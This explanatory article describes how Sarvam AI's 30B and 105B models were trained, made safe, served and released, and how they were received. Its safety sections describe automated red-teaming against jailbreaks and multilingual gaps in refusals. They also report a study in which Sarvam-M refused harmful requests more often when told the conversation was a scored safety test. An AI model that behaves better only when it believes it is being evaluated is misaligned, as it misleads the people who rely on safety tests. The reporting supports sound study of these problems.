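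The examples also included agent traces, step-by-step records of a model using tools. In a trace for a programming task, the model might open a file, run a failing test, read the error, change a line and run the test again. Sarvam AI generated traces in simulated environments and in real code repositories. A simulated environment, such as an imitation of a shop's booking system, can supply any number of varied tasks. Real repositories add the messy code that programmers face. Unlike ordinary questions and answers, the traces gave the model practice in deciding what to do after a tool returns a result.

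### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the models attempted tasks, and training made higher-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use. Some required a single reply, and others took several turns.

The score, or reward, came from two kinds of test. For tasks with a checkable result, a program compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code. For other qualities, such as instruction following, format, structure and overall quality, Sarvam used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader applies. The grader in such systems is usually another language model. Checkable rewards are harder for a model to exploit. Rubrics can score a response with no single correct answer, such as a polite reply in Kannada, but the score then depends on how well the grader knows Kannada. Sarvam also rewarded structured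 reasoning, short answers and correct tool calls.

#### Scoring attempts against each other

Sarvam used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method DeepSeek published in 2024 that scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. This accounts for difficulty, since a correct answer is unremarkable on an easy sum but may be the model's first success in dozens of attempts on an olympiad problem. Older methods instead trained a second network to predict the expected reward.

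The model writes a group of attempts with rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other attempts.

If the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training reinforces each success more strongly than it discourages each failure.

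#### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them.

With a success rate of *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all end the same way is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 72% |
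| 95% or 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0 |

When the model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, about two-thirds of the groups of eight attempts are therefore wasted, compared with less than 1 percent when it solves the problem half the time.

Sarvam dealt with this in two steps. Before training, it tested the prompts on open-source models and early versions of its own models, and removed those that the models always or never solved. During training, it used the model's current success rate on each prompt to estimate how much it could learn from further attempts, and divided a fixed number of attempts among the prompts accordingly. Sarvam compares this to the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Here the items are attempts, and the limit is the number that the chips can generate. The distribution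 has to change during training because problems of medium difficulty become easy as the model learns to solve them.

The table also gives a reason to make more attempts at hard problems. At a success rate of 5 percent, going from 8 attempts to 32 cuts the share of wasted groups from 66 to 19 percent. At 50 percent, the extra attempts mainly make the estimate less noisy. Sarvam has not published the formula that determines how its system weighs these two benefits.

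#### Limiting each update

Training usually updates the model several times from one batch of attempts, so by the later updates the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the attempts. To correct for this, the program computes a ratio for each token, ρ = *p* / *q*, where *p* is the probability the model now gives the token and *q* is the probability it gave the token when it wrote the attempt.

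In standard GRPO, each token contributes the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ)*A*, where clip(ρ) is the ratio limited to a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio for a token in a good attempt exceeds 1.2, the token's contribution is constant, so the token no longer affects the update.

This is a problem for rare but useful tokens. Suppose a successful attempt contains the word "wait" just before the model corrects an error. If the word's probability was 0.02 when the model wrote it and is now 0.05, its ratio is 2.5, and the standard method drops it even though it may be the most important token to reinforce.

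CISPO, a method that the Chinese company MiniMax published in 2025, keeps such tokens. Each contributes

clip(ρ) × *A* × log *p*

and the program treats clip(ρ) as a fixed weight. In the example, with the same upper limit, "wait" counts with a weight of 1.2 instead of 2.5, but it still counts. Sarvam AI describes its own objective as "inspired by CISPO" and more stable than the standard kind. It has not published the formula, so its version may differ from MiniMax's.

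#### No penalty for drifting

DeepSeek's original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. The penalty stops the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, but it also holds back useful changes, and the reference model uses memory and computing power.

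Sarvam left out the penalty for moving away from the old model because staying close to that model conflicts with earning more reward. This argument is good for mathematics, where checkable answers restrain the model, but weaker for behaviour that the rewards do not measure. Sarvam's list of reinforcement learning tasks does not mention safety, so the models could have become less likely to refuse dangerous requests than they were after fine-tuning, without any score falling. No published measurement shows whether this happened.

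#### Generating and training at the same time

One attempt may end after 500 tokens and another may run to 50,000. If every chip has to wait for the longest attempt before the next update, most of them sit idle. Sarvam's asynchronous system ran generation, scoring and updates at the same time, so chips that finished early started new attempts immediately.

The drawback is that some attempts are stale, meaning an older version of the model wrote them. The ratio ρ corrects for small differences between versions but becomes unreliable for large ones, so Sarvam limited the age of the attempts it used. With a limit of four updates, for example, the program would discard an attempt from version 100 once training had passed version 104. A tight limit keeps the data recent but discards many long attempts, which are often on the hardest problems.

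Sarvam AI reports that learning stayed consistent throughout reinforcement learning, with no sign of reward collapse. It gives no scores from before and after this stage, so how much it added to the models' abilities is unknown.

### Safety training

Sarvam trained the models on safety during supervised fine-tuning. It wrote a taxonomy of risks, both general and specific to India, and an internal specification of how the models should behave. The specification was inspired by the "constitutions" that leading AI companies have published for their models.

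Sarvam AI does not list the India-specific risks, but Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), an article in the magazine of IIT Madras, gives possible examples. Fraudsters in India often exploit UPI, the country's instant payment system, or trick people into revealing one-time passwords. Others try to obtain details from Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. A model whose safety data came from the United States might not recognise requests related to such fraud as suspicious.

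Sarvam also used automated red-teaming to find prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards, including jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request or give the model reasons to ignore its rules. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually built around another language model, writes attacks and keeps those that succeed. Sarvam paired each successful attack with a safe answer that followed its policy and added the pairs to the training data. Such training works best against attacks like those the program found, and the release post includes no test of the models against other attacks.

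### Outside tests of safety and bias

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of nine models' advice on pay in India's technology sector, found the widest gaps between demographic groups in Sarvam 105B's answers. The 39,150 prompts covered starting salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. The researchers kept the details of each case the same and changed only one fact about a person, such as caste, religion, home region, gender, disability, or city or village background. They wrote every prompt in both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online.

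The gap for each pair of otherwise identical prompts is the difference between the two answers as a percentage of their average. The 105B's mean gap was 37.9 percent, about the gap between salaries of ₹6 lakh and ₹8.8 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000). DeepSeek V3.2 had the next largest at 32.7 percent, Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest at 8.1, and the average of the nine models was 20.2. About three quarters of the 105B's pairs had gaps of more than 10 percent. Its gaps were slightly smaller in Hinglish than in English, and starting salary estimates contributed most to its gaps.

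Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently the same groups came out ahead from prompt to prompt. The 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest, so the 105B's results do not show that it consistently favours some groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had much smaller gaps but a more stable ranking of groups. Some of the 105B's result may therefore reflect salary estimates that change unpredictably with the wording of the prompt. That is still bad for a person who relies on a single answer, but it would need a different remedy from consistent favouritism.

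The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever a provider allowed it, to compare the models more fairly. Sarvam trained the 105B to reason before it answers, so its gaps might be smaller with reasoning on. The researchers used the version Sarvam offered online around May 2026.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined how the 30B refuses harmful requests. They started from the known tendency of multilingual models to refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a language with less training text. The model may fail to detect the harm in the second language, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway.

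Researchers gave the 30B model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and compared the model's internal vectors. In the middle layers, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts looked almost the same in all six languages. The refusal formed in later layers, where the experts most associated with harm in English barely overlapped with those in the Indian languages. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for harm at each step, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and began to refuse only 4 percent of the harmless ones.

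So the 30B seems to detect harmful requests in all these languages but refuse them unevenly. If that is right, Sarvam could improve refusals in, say, Punjabi without training the model from scratch to detect harm in that language. The study covers one kind of behaviour and relies mostly on a language model to label refusals. It gives no refusal rates by language for the 30B, so it does not show how large the weakness is.

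Kompella and Mahajan also found that when the 30B model replied in an Indian language, 90 to 95 percent of its intermediate reasoning was in Latin characters, apparently English. The reasoning examples it was trained on were probably mostly English too.

Other safety research covers Sarvam-M, the 2025 model that Sarvam adapted from Mistral Small. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) found that it refused up to 80 percent of jailbreak attempts spread over several turns, the same as Google's Gemma 2 27B and compared with 40 percent for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These results do not apply to the 2026 models, which have different weights and training.

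A second study of Sarvam-M, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), tested it and three other models with harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, varying a note at the start. When the note described the conversation as a scored safety test, the refusal rate in the Indian languages rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points. Safety scores for the 30B and 105B could also be too high if the models can detect when they are being tested.

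### What Sarvam has not disclosed

The release post and the model pages leave out most of what another developer would need to repeat the training.

| Stage | Missing information |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Shares of each category and language; names of the ten favoured languages; amount of synthetic text and the models that wrote it; number of distinct tokens |
| Pre-training runs | Tokens in each phase; chips and days used |
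| Supervised fine-tuning | Number of examples; names of the open datasets; models that wrote the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Exact objective; attempts per problem; age limit for attempts; number of updates; grader for the rubrics |
| Safety | Risk taxonomy; model specification; refusal rates and other test results |

Each language's share of the training data matters most for these models. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a weak answer in Maithili comes from too little text, poor text or something later in training. A company that wants to adapt the 30B to Maithili would have to test how well the model already handles the language.

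The origin of the fine-tuning answers matters because a model that learns from another model's answers tends to pick up some of its style and mistakes. Sarvam could have produced the answers "internally" with its own models or by running another company's open-weight model on its own servers. Either is compatible with training from scratch, which only means that the weights did not start from an existing model's.

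Nvidia and AI4Bharat have shown that developers can publish such details. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, they give the number of tokens in each language and script for their own corpus of translated text, and link every document to its English original. They also released the code and tested how the share of Indian-language text affects a model's English. Their survey of earlier work shows that Indian model developers have seldom done the same. It lists the training data of Sarvam-1 and the BharatGen consortium's Param-1 and Param-2 as closed.

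## Making the models fast enough for phone calls and laptops

Sarvam 30B answers phone calls on Samvaad, the company's platform for conversational agents. A caller who hears nothing for a few seconds may think the line has dropped, so the model has to reply quickly even when many people call at once. To speed up replies, NVIDIA engineers helped Sarvam rewrite parts of the software that runs the model.

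### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A server handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. The server already has all the prompt's tokens, so it can send thousands of them through a layer together and use each weight many times after reading it from memory once. This means prefill is limited mainly by the chip's arithmetic speed. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time and has to read the weights again for every token, so the main limit is memory speed.

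An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. To generate one token for a single user, it reads about 3.4 billion of the 30B's parameters, or 6.8 GB at two bytes each, which takes about 2 milliseconds. Servers normally save time by generating one token for each of many users in a single pass. This helps a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one, because different users' tokens use different experts. If 32 tokens each go to 6 of 128 experts at random, together they use about 78 percent of the experts in a layer. The chip then reads about 25 billion parameters per pass, which takes about 15 milliseconds.

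That is as long as the whole pass may take. NVIDIA gives two limits for Sarvam's voice agents, which 95 percent of requests have to meet:

- The first token must arrive within 1,000 milliseconds.
- Each later token must follow within 15 milliseconds of the one before.

The second limit amounts to 67 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks. The agent probably needs this speed because speech software sounds more natural when it has a whole phrase, and because a tool such as a booking system can't respond until the model finishes writing its request.

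The limits also rule out reasoning during a call. The 30B typically writes 500 to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, according to *Sarvam-30B — IQ2_M GGUF*, the page for a compressed version of the model. At 15 milliseconds per token, this would keep the caller waiting 7.5 to 30 seconds. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* describes a separate variant of the 105B for voice agents, with reasoning always off.

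### Where the time went

Sarvam and NVIDIA modelled typical traffic as prompts averaging 3,584 tokens, with replies of 128 tokens. They served the 30B on two H100s with SGLang, an open-source serving program. SGLang stores the KV caches of requests in a tree, so requests that begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. Calls to the same voice agent probably all begin with the same instructions, so the server needs to process those instructions only once.

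Each chip held 64 of the 128 experts in every layer and computed attention for its own share of the requests. In simulations, the server best met the limits with 32 to 64 requests at a time. The engineers then timed each kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, in one layer with 32 requests.

The large matrix multiplications already ran well. Much of the waste came from two smaller steps, choosing the experts and encoding positions, where the chip repeatedly launched new kernels and reread the same data. The table shows prefill times for one layer in microseconds, with some of NVIDIA's rows combined.

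| Step | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 560 | 134 | One merged kernel, and a copy of the router on each chip |
| Normalizing and rotating queries and keys | 414 | 54 | One merged kernel |
| Attention | 322 | 296 | A different attention program for each phase |
| Selected experts | 1,103 | 1,080 | Tuned settings |
| Shared expert | 216 | 215 | Runs at the same time as routing |
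| Communication between chips | 517 | 499 | None |
| Other attention steps | 300 | 297 | None |
| Total | 3,432 | 2,575 | |

Routing and position encoding account for 92 percent of the time saved. The original software scored the experts and picked the best ones in several kernels, each of which wrote its results to memory for the next to read. A single merged kernel now does both jobs. A layer's router has only about half a million parameters, so each chip can hold its own copy and choose experts without communicating with the other chip. The new position-encoding kernel normalizes and rotates the queries and keys in one pass while they are still in the chip's fast cache.

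The shared expert takes as long as before, but it can start before the router finishes. The total in the table still includes the shared expert's full time, so the real time per layer may be slightly lower.

This work cut layer time by 25 percent, from 3,432 to 2,575 microseconds. NVIDIA's heading for it has a 34 percent cut, but that is roughly the increase in speed, since a layer that takes three quarters of the time runs a third faster.

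Over 19 layers, the saving shortens a prefill pass from about 65 to 49 milliseconds. Both times are far below the one-second limit for the first token. Requests approach that limit mainly when they wait behind others, so faster passes help by shortening the queue.

### Scheduling the two phases

By default, SGLang finishes processing a batch of prompts (prefill) before it returns to writing replies (decode). This leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle during decode and much of its memory bandwidth during prefill. The engineers switched on mixed batching, in which the chip processes part of a new prompt in the same pass as the next tokens of ongoing replies. Throughput, the amount of work the server completes in a given time, rose by 15 percent.

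Mixed batching delays ongoing replies because they share the chip with the prompt, but NVIDIA found the delay marginal and well within the 15-millisecond limit. The method suits Sarvam's phone calls because their prompts are long and their replies are short. For workloads with long replies, NVIDIA suggests splitting prompts into smaller pieces or not mixing.

Communication between the two chips still took almost a fifth of each layer's time. With 8-bit weights, the whole 30B model fits on one H100, so the engineers stopped splitting the experts between chips and put a full copy of the model on each. They used one chip only for prefill and the other only for decode, and tokens no longer had to travel between chips to reach their experts. Each user's reply came 1.5 times as fast as in the original setup, and the first token arrived much sooner, though NVIDIA does not say by how much.

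This arrangement, called disaggregated serving, adds a delay because the first chip must send each prompt's KV cache to the second. The 30B's cache is small enough to keep that delay short. At 19 KiB per token, a prompt of 3,584 tokens produces about 70 MB, which two linked H100s can transfer in less than a millisecond.

The three gains cannot simply be multiplied, because the 25 percent applies to prefill time, the 15 percent to total throughput and the factor of 1.5 to the speed of each reply. Running prefill and decode on separate chips also rules out mixing the two on the same chip. NVIDIA puts the combined gain from the software changes on H100s at a factor of two.

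### The fourfold gain on Blackwell

NVIDIA's main result is a fourfold speedup on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. The software changes account for a factor of two, and the newer chip together with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that Blackwell can process directly, accounts for another factor of two. The comparison holds each user's speed at 75 tokens a second, or one every 13 milliseconds, which meets the limit for phone calls. At higher speeds per user, the gain from the chip and NVFP4 rises to a factor of 2.8.

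The second factor therefore combines the effects of faster hardware and quantization. A Blackwell chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second, about 2.4 times as many as an H100, and 4-bit weights take half the space of 8-bit ones. NVIDIA does not separate the two effects and gives no test scores for the 4-bit version of the 30B, so these results don't show whether the faster model answers as well as the 8-bit one. NVIDIA says the H100 is its most widely deployed chip in India, and H100 owners get only the gain from software.

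### Sarvam's comparisons with Qwen3

Sarvam AI published its own speed comparisons with the release. It compared its models mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3, but in the text it names Qwen3 only for the H100 comparison.

| Hardware | Reported gain for the 30B | Baseline named in the text |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3 to 6 times the throughput per chip | Qwen3, size not given |
| L40S, a cheaper data-centre chip | 1.5 to 3 times the throughput | None |
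| MacBook Pro M3, with 4-bit weights | 20 to 40 percent more tokens a second | None |
| Not stated, with the tokenizer counted | Up to 10 times | None, presumably Qwen3 |

For the L40S and the MacBook, the baseline could be Qwen3 or the 30B itself on standard software. This matters to a buyer because figures measured against Qwen3 would compare two models, while figures measured against the 30B would only show how much Sarvam's engineers improved their own model.

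The H100 result reflects several advantages. If the rival was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the closest in size, its KV cache takes five times as much memory per token, so a server running it can hold fewer conversations at once, whatever the software. Sarvam also used its own optimized kernels and does not say whether it tuned Qwen3 as carefully. However, it measured these speeds without disaggregated serving, the setup NVIDIA found best for phone calls.

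The tenfold figure is plausible for text in Indian languages. Shravan found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs more than four times as many tokens per word as Sarvam's, averaged over 11 Indian languages. Multiplying that by the threefold to sixfold gain would give a total gain of more than tenfold. The tenfold gain would not apply to English, where tokenizers differ little.

Sarvam optimized the 105B in a similar way for servers. It wrote kernels for the model's compressed attention and split the vocabulary across chips, so each chip calculates probabilities for only some of the 262,000 possible next tokens. The release post charts the resulting speeds but gives no overall figure for the speedup.

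### How much memory the models need

Both models come with 16-bit weights. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up decode because the chip has less to read. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 128 and stores one scale for each group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the scale can be 0.01, and the method stores each weight in the group as a whole number from −7 to 7. A weight of 0.034 is stored as 3, which becomes 0.03 when multiplied by the scale.

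A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Artificial Analysis lists 32.2 billion parameters for the smaller model (*Sarvam 30B (High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*) and 106 billion for the larger one.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Sarvam 105B | 212 GB | 106 GB | 53 GB |

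Real files are usually somewhat larger because they include the scales and keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The KV cache needs additional memory, up to 2.5 GB per user for the 30B and 4.8 GB for the 105B when the context window is full.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 105B model at 16 bits needs at least three, and usually four in practice because serving software divides the attention heads evenly among them. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* provides official 8-bit weights and commands for running them on two chips with an 8-bit KV cache. At 4 bits, the weights would fit on one H100.

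Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b-gguf* is a 4-bit version of the smaller model for personal computers, and it runs in free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. The format averages nearly 5 bits per weight, so the file takes up almost 20 GB. That is too large for a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but 32 GB leaves room for other programs. An outside developer has compressed the 30B to about 10 GB with a 2-bit format.

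### What quantization costs in quality

Several outsiders compressed the 30B for a contest that the governments of France and India ran with UNESCO and the Sustainable AI Coalition. According to the coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge*, the winner in each category was the version that used the least energy while meeting an accuracy threshold. The coalition's *FAQ SHEET* explains that the organizers measured energy over a whole set of tests, some in Indian languages, rather than per token. A compressed model that gave longer answers would therefore lose some of its energy savings.

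The French consultancy Wavestone won the category for Sarvam's model in July 2026. Wavestone (2026) reports "45% resource optimization" with performance maintained.

Another version, MehulChourasia's *sarvam-30b-compressed*, stores nearly all the weights in 4 bits and takes up 17 GB. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, it used about 41 percent as much energy as the original. The developer kept the router at full precision because rounding its numbers changed which experts it chose and ruined the output. Compressing the large output matrix also saved a lot of energy.

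| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Following instructions | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Medical questions | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Science questions | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| General knowledge, Hindi | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| General knowledge, Bengali | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| General knowledge, Telugu | 0.76 | 0.73 |

With only about 100 questions per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The results make a large loss of quality unlikely in these three languages. They provide little evidence about Santali or Kashmiri, where the model had less training text and may already be less accurate.

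QuantTrio's *sarvam 30b AWQ* reports similarly small changes on eight measures, from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2.3. Several of these measures are weak evidence because the uncompressed model also did badly on them. It scored 43 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 percent. Sarvam reports a score of 85 percent on the same exam.

### Speed measured by outsiders

No outsider has published a test of the 30B against the limits for phone calls. Artificial Analysis, which measures the speed of online model services, had no speed data for the 30B in August 2026 because it found no company offering it. Vultr tested the model under increasing load, but used eight Blackwell chips. NVIDIA had found that one chip served the model most efficiently.

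inferencerlabs' *sarvamai 30b MLX 10bit* measured about 44 tokens a second on a desktop with an Apple M3 Ultra chip, using 10-bit weights and 42 GiB of memory. That is about 32 words of Hindi a second, much faster than anyone reads. With reasoning on, though, the user would wait 11 to 45 seconds for the answer to begin. A MacBook has slower memory, but with the official 4-bit file it would have to read only about half as much data for each token.

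## From the February 2026 announcement to the March release

Sarvam announced both models on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* that the company promised to release both as open source and hoped developers, businesses and government agencies would use them in place of foreign systems. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, said the company could now "bring our own AI to a billion Indians", according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani.AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI Summit*. He also said the 105B was about as capable as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model about six times its size (South First's *Sarvam AI unveils LLMs trained for Indian languages* (2026)).

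Kumar told the audience that Sarvam had built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency". Padmanabhan took this to mean that Sarvam used no external datasets, but it did use them. Its release post mentions web pages and open datasets. Kumar may have meant only that Sarvam did not depend on another company's data.

### Speech, vision and the summit demonstration

In one demonstration, a chatbot named Vikram, after the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, talked in Hindi, Punjabi and other languages over a basic keypad phone. Such a phone cannot store even the 30B model, so the language model must have run on a server. Because both models accept and produce only text, a phone conversation also needs one model to transcribe the caller's speech and another to read the reply aloud.

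Sarvam had updated its speech models shortly before the summit. Sarvam AI's *Latest news* dates the text-to-speech model Bulbul V3 to 5 February and the transcription model Saaras V3 to 10 February. According to the Press Information Bureau, Saaras covers all 22 scheduled languages and can handle mixed-language speech and the narrow sound range of phone lines. Bulbul has 39 voices but speaks only 11 Indian languages, so a voice agent that uses both models can transcribe twice as many languages as it can speak.

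Sarvam Vision, which reads printed and handwritten documents, also came out on 5 February. South First reports that the model scored 84.3 percent on olmOCR-Bench, a test of extracting text from documents. That score covers only the English part of the test, so it does not measure how well the model reads Tamil or Odia.

### Corrections to the early figures

Some reports from the summit put the number of active parameters at 1 billion for the 30B and 9 billion for the 105B. Sarvam AI's model pages list 2.4 billion for the 30B, not counting the vocabulary, and 10.3 billion for the 105B. Both of Sarvam's numbers agree with the published dimensions, so the summit figures were too low.

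Reports also gave the 30B a context window of 32,000 tokens, and some repeated this figure in March. The released model accepts 131,072 tokens. Sarvam AI's online service allowed 64K, so the 32,000 figure may have been an earlier limit of the service.

### The release of 6 March

Sources date the release to either 5 or 6 March, and the evidence for 6 March is better. Open Source For You dates the official announcement to 6 March, and a listing of Sarvam AI's release post and the model-comparison site LLM Stats give the same date. Vultr gives 5 March. The files seem to be slightly older. The 105B's page includes a citation note dated 3 March, and the government's listing of the 30B is time-stamped 4 March. Sarvam probably uploaded the files over several days and announced them on the 6th.

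The weights are on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, and on AI Kosh, the Indian government's repository. By December 2026, AI Kosh had recorded 764 downloads of the 105B model and 221 of the 30B. Hugging Face recorded 1,399 downloads in one month for the 8-bit version of the 105B alone, so most users seem to have preferred Hugging Face.

Developers who did not want to run the models themselves could send requests to Sarvam's servers through its API, which was free at first, according to Artificial Analysis. The API uses the same request format as OpenAI's, so developers can adapt existing programs with few changes.

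Sarvam also uses both models in its own products. The 105B runs Indus, a chat assistant for complex questions and multi-step tasks that Sarvam launched as a limited beta on 20 February (The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*). In one demonstration from the release post, a user in Vijayawada wanted to take up pickleball. The model searched separately for courts, equipment, rules and prices, then wrote a guide in Telugu with the nearest courts and the likely cost in rupees. In another, the 105B ran inside Claude Code, software from the American company Anthropic, and wrote a working web encyclopedia of Pokémon from a single prompt. Sarvam chose these examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds at such tasks.

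The 30B model powers the voice-agent platform Samvaad. The Press Information Bureau, citing Sarvam's website, reports that the company's conversational service has handled more than 100 million interactions, with a delay of under 500 milliseconds. The interaction count dates from the week of the summit, so most of those interactions probably involved earlier models.

### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

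Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence, lets anyone run, copy, modify and sell the models for any purpose without paying Sarvam or asking permission.

Suppose a hospital group trains the 30B further on its own medical notes and sells the result to other hospitals. Under the licence, it has to:

- include a copy of the licence,
- keep Sarvam's copyright and attribution notices,
- mark the files it has changed.

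The group can keep its modified weights secret and sell them under its own terms. A copyleft licence, such as the one for Linux, would require it to share the modified version with its customers under that same licence.

The licence also covers any Sarvam patents needed to use the models, but a user who sues over patents in the models loses that protection. The licence gives no right to market a product under Sarvam's name. It also provides no warranty, so Sarvam generally has no liability under the licence if the hospital's version gives bad medical advice.

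Sarvam cannot revoke the licence for users who keep to its terms. Within months, Sarvam deprecated the 30B on its API and told customers to move to the 105B, but companies that had downloaded the 30B could continue to use it.

### "Open source" and open weights

Sarvam calls both models open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit usually treated as the authority on that term for software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. The developer must also publish what a skilled person would need to modify it properly, including the training code and a detailed account of the data.

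| Component | Requirement | Sarvam's release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Available under open terms | Yes, for both models |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Available under an open-source licence | Yes, with instructions for Transformers, vLLM and SGLang |
| Training code | Complete, including the code that processes and filters data | No |
| Training data | A description detailed enough to build a substantially equivalent system; the data itself can stay private | Neither the data nor such a description |

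The models therefore do not meet the definition, and "open-weight" is the more accurate term. Some of the training software is public because Sarvam used NVIDIA's libraries, but Sarvam has not published its own additions.

Smartprix's *Sarvam AI Just Made India's Most Credible Argument for Sovereign AI* raised this problem before the release. It noted that Sarvam had promised the weights, and argued that "open source needs to actually mean open source". Most companies that publish weights use the term as loosely as Sarvam does, but the American institute Ai2 published the training data and code for OLMo 3.1, one of the models Sarvam compared with the 30B.

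The missing parts may matter little to a business building a product, since it can adapt the weights without them. They matter more to researchers, who cannot, for example, check whether the training data contains test questions.

### Running the models in the first weeks

The weights were free to download but difficult to run at first. Many companies serve models with vLLM, an open-source program that needs specific code for each new model design. When Sarvam released the models, vLLM's developers had not yet accepted the code for them. Sarvam offered two workarounds. Users could install a modified vLLM from source, an option Sarvam labelled "hard", or run a script that installed vLLM 0.15.0, added the two models to its list of supported designs and downloaded the code to run them.

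For the 8-bit version of the 105B, users also had to switch off one of vLLM's optimizations, or the server would hang during startup and crash. A company that already used vLLM for other models would have had to maintain a separate patched copy for Sarvam's. The problem was temporary, and Vultr's instructions for the 30B use the standard vLLM 0.18.0.

Transformers, a popular library for loading models, could run both models from the start, but users had to let it execute Python code that came with the weights. Some companies forbid this because such code could do anything on their machines.

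People who run models on ordinary computers mostly use programs such as llama.cpp, which need a model in the GGUF file format, and Sarvam had not provided one. A request for GGUF files became the most popular post on the 30B's Hugging Face page, with 15 expressions of support. Sarvam later published an official GGUF version.

Other users complained that they could not turn off the 30B's reasoning. Sarvam's API had a setting for this, but reasoning was on by default and counted towards the maximum length of a reply. With a low maximum, the model could use up all its tokens on reasoning and return no answer.

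Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction* (2026) quotes Sudipta Biswas, a co-founder of the software company Floworks, as saying that open-source projects need to come "in a pre-packaged manner" for more people to use them. The delay in GGUF support was a particular drawback for the 30B, which Sarvam had promoted as suitable for laptops.

### Reception in India and abroad

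*India's First Sovereign AI Startup* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes thousands of students, developers and professionals queuing at Sarvam's pavilion at the summit, and credits the 105B to a team of about 15 young engineers. Home minister Amit Shah held up Sarvam as an example of why the future belongs to India. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also praised the models, according to TelecomLive's *Sarvam 30B and 105B AI models are now open-source*.

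Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, describes the 30B and 105B models as India's largest models pre-trained from scratch. Some coverage was less careful. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) exaggerates by calling them India's first foundational AI models, since Sarvam itself had pre-trained the much smaller Sarvam-1 in 2024.

Skeptics mainly questioned the benchmark claims. Smartprix objected that Sarvam had chosen the tests itself and announced the results at a government-hosted event, and it called for outside researchers to reproduce the results. It added that all AI companies optimize for the tests they publish. Sarvam published the prompts for its new Indian-language test with the release, so others can repeat that test. In April, Artificial Analysis found that both models trailed similar-sized competitors on its overall index, though the 105B did comparatively well on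 some tasks involving tools.

Early users were divided too. One welcomed the idea of models from more countries but thought the chat version was about two years behind the best and complained that it confidently stated falsehoods. Artificial Analysis also found that both models tended to guess rather than decline to answer.

### The charge of copying DeepSeek

The sharpest criticism was that Sarvam had copied a Chinese model. Rao (2026), in *Is Sarvam A DeepSeek Clone?*, recounts how critics on X examined the 105B's configuration file, which lists its dimensions and settings, and called the model a scaled-down clone of DeepSeek's architecture. One person gave the file to ChatGPT, which labelled the model a "Mini DeepSeek-V2 style model", and many others shared the answer. Sarvam was vulnerable to this criticism because it had built Sarvam-M on a French model the year before.

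Kumar replied that his team admired DeepSeek, had learned from its research, and had achieved its own results with fewer people and a smaller model. A Sarvam engineer wrote that the company had trained all its models from scratch.

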